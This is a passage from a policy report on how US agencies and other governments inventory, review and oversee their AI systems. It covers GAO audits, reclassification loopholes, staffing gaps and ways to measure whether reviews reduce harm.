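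The benefits agency's summaries could pass the personnel office's test at first and fail it once caseworkers stop opening the files. The agency could check its computer logs to see whether this had happened. If caseworkers opened the full file for 95% of claims one year and 30% the next, the reason for the label would no longer hold.

Friedler, who worked on the Biden memorandum, suggested to FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many more tools, and agencies are already struggling to review the ones they have.

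*Pilots* are exempt because an agency needs to try a tool on real work before it can know how well the tool performs. OMB requires pilots to be limited in scale and duration, and to follow the minimum practices where practicable. According to FedScoop, ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status in its July update. The tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the change, and it removed the tool's safeguard entries, which were all marked "in-progress".

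An agency can honestly reclassify a tool as a pilot if it also cuts back the tool's use. For the benefits agency, a real pilot might cover one regional office and 5,000 files, and end automatically after three months. If offices nationwide kept using the summaries, calling them a pilot would change only the paperwork.

Waivers exist because following a practice can sometimes do more harm than skipping it. For example, an agency might reasonably postpone retesting a flood-warning tool during a storm. Few agencies have used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, so the waiver was apparently unnecessary.

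Reclassifying a use may be easier than obtaining a waiver. An agency must report a waiver to OMB and certify it every year, while reclassification can remove the use from the review requirements altogether. The number of waivers is therefore a poor measure of how many uses escape review. A better public record would keep the old entry beside the new one, with the date, the reason and the name of the official who approved the change.

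### Complete fields at Homeland Security

In February 2026, GAO found that Homeland Security's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). GAO checked the inventory's contents, not the systems' accuracy or effects on people.

ICE officers use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people and match their faces against government records. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered in the app's entry that it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols", but it published no results from that monitoring and no error rate. ICE also wrote that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates.

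A reader needs to know what someone measured and what happened next. The benefits agency could write that caseworkers checked 1,140 summaries between March and May, that 31 left out an important fact, and that the agency now requires a second check of handwritten forms. This would take little more space than "yes", and the next reviewers could compare their own count with the earlier one.

The inventory can also omit systems, even when its entries are complete. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that the department had excluded 66 AI uses on its internal list from public reporting without formal justification. Lawfare reports that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, according to records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit, but only 23 were in the public inventory. Some omissions are legitimate because an agency may have to protect an investigation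 or classified work. An outside auditor can check those reasons in private and publish the number of omissions.

### GAO's study of the Defense Department

OMB's combined inventory leaves out the Defense Department. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the department follows Responsible AI, its own programme for safe and trustworthy AI. The department reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

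GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives their answers.

| Answer | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Said the system's outputs would receive continuous monitoring | 7 |
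| Did not know whether the outputs would receive it | 3 |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Said no requirements for the use matched the department's Responsible AI principles | 4 |

GAO cautions that ten selected uses can't represent the whole department. The survey also took place between June and August 2025, so some respondents may have decided since then whether to monitor outputs. Even so, officials should normally know before a system goes into use whether someone will monitor its outputs.

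The central oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, a figure that Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

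The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials prioritized other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials in four parts of the department said they had problems in that period that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting good practices from others while it built its own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO warns that it could stop again because it still has no charter.

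GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations, but GAO has set no completion date. The department's January 2026 strategy calls for faster adoption of AI, which will give the oversight office more systems to follow.

### Registers in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands

Other governments also publish records of their automated systems. Their counts come from different years and cover different kinds of system, so they can't be used to rank the countries.

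| Country | What public bodies publish | Count | Number of systems that should be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Impact assessments of automated decision systems | 22 by August 2024 | Unknown |
| United Kingdom | Records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 33 by January 2025 | Unknown |
| Netherlands | Entries in a national algorithm register | About 5% of the AI systems that auditors counted in 2024 | 433 AI systems, though registration was not yet a legal duty |

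Canada's count was five when officials carried out the third review of the directive, and it later rose to 22. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that nearly half of the 22 assessments covered systems at the immigration department. Departments carry out their own assessments and don't have to consult the central team, although a central official said that doing so makes the assessments stronger. In 2025, Canada also launched a wider register of AI systems with more than 400 entries. Many of these systems don't need an impact assessment because they don't help make decisions about people, so subtracting 22 from 400 would not give the number of missing assessments.

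The British government made its standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported the count of 33 records in March 2025 and criticised the slow progress. A 2023 National Audit Office survey found that 37% of 87 government bodies were already using AI. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public, including some that don't use AI, so this survey can't show how many records are missing either.

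The Dutch figure is more useful because it has a denominator. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were trying out, then checked how many of those systems were in the register. It also found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they used. An auditor in any country could repeat this survey, but it would still miss systems that organisations forgot or chose not to report.

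France's 2016 Digital Republic Act requires authorities to tell people when they have used an algorithm to help make a decision about them, disclose the algorithm on request, and let people appeal to a human. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) calls this arguably the international gold standard. The law lets affected people start a check, but it works only if authorities send the notices.

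Publishing an assessment can help people outside government even when the assessment is imperfect. Kaye describes how William Tao, a Canadian immigration lawyer, found an unusually detailed document published with the assessment of a tool that sorts applications for a youth work programme. Tao and other lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requirements and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. They could then question those factors on a client's behalf.

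### What reviewers need

A reviewer can complete a form without the time to test the system, the access to examine it or the power to stop it. Reviewers need enough staff, access to the system, independence from the project and authority over its use.

**Staff.** Suppose a department has 60 high-impact uses and a proper review takes 200 hours. Reviewing each use once a year takes 12,000 hours, the work of about seven full-time people. If the department employs only three, each use gets a review about every 29 months. A hosted model that lasts eighteen months could then be retired before anyone reviews it.

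Federal AI hiring has slowed. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time listings that explicitly required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to spring 2026. GAO notes that Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact AI uses than any other agency, reported difficulty complying with federal AI policy and hiring AI staff. Will reports that the Agriculture Department official who called constant human checking "untenable" also wants AI agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run alone only at an agency with strong risk management and well-protected networks. Limits like these can reduce the work of checking, but someone has to design and test them.

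Reviewers can lack access to the information and tools they need. An Air Force respondent told GAO that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks. Reviewers can still test a closed model without seeing its inner workings, but they need an account, realistic files and permission to test the whole system, including any instructions the supplier has added.

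The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (M-25-21, 2025) requires each agency's chief AI officer to promote AI adoption and also to set up the independent review of high-impact uses. That officer may understand AI better than anyone else in the agency, but also has a reason to want a quick approval. The benefits agency could borrow a reviewer from another department or have its internal auditors choose one. Neither the project's manager nor its vendor should be able to edit the findings.

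GAO can investigate agencies and recommend changes, but it cannot order agencies to make them. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about federal AI requirements. By July 2025 the agencies had implemented four, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A new administration replaced some of the rules during that time, which may explain part of the delay. Within an agency, a reviewer could have the power to suspend use of an AI system until a senior official publicly overrules the decision and takes responsibility for the system by name.

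### Whether reviews changed systems or prevented harm

The inventories and audits contain much more evidence that agencies completed reviews than that the reviews made a difference.

| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews took place | Compliance entries for 90 deployed uses at Veterans Affairs; 22 published assessments in Canada | How thorough most of them were |
| Reviews changed systems | Four uses withdrawn at Veterans Affairs; Labor's statement about paused or ended uses | What the reviewers found, and whether the agency would have withdrawn the use anyway |
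| Reviews prevented harm | No measurements in these inventories and audits | Harm rates with and without a review |

Withdrawals are the best sign of an effect, but agencies stop using software for many reasons. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 US inventory had been retired, and some of those tools may have been replaced by newer ones. By July, ICE had retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to estimate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. It gave no reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop her guess was that the tool hadn't helped as ICE intended. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs after about half a year, again without explanation.

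Reviews may also have effects that inventories don't show. A manager who knows that a reviewer will ask for error rates might drop a bad idea before anyone builds it. A reviewer might also persuade a team to add a second check, and the inventory entry might not change.

The benefits agency could measure the effect by reviewing half of its regional offices first and the other half six months later. Suppose it stops 20,000 payments a year, 1% of them wrongly. If a review halved the error rate, the agency would need to check about 4,700 stopped payments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would stop about 5,000 payments in six months, which is just enough. At ten minutes a case, the checks would take almost 1,600 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time employee.

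The agency should choose the first group at random, since managers might otherwise volunteer their best offices. It would also need more cases if errors cluster in a few offices. If the first reviews uncovered a serious fault, the agency would have to fix it everywhere immediately, which would protect claimants but end the comparison early.
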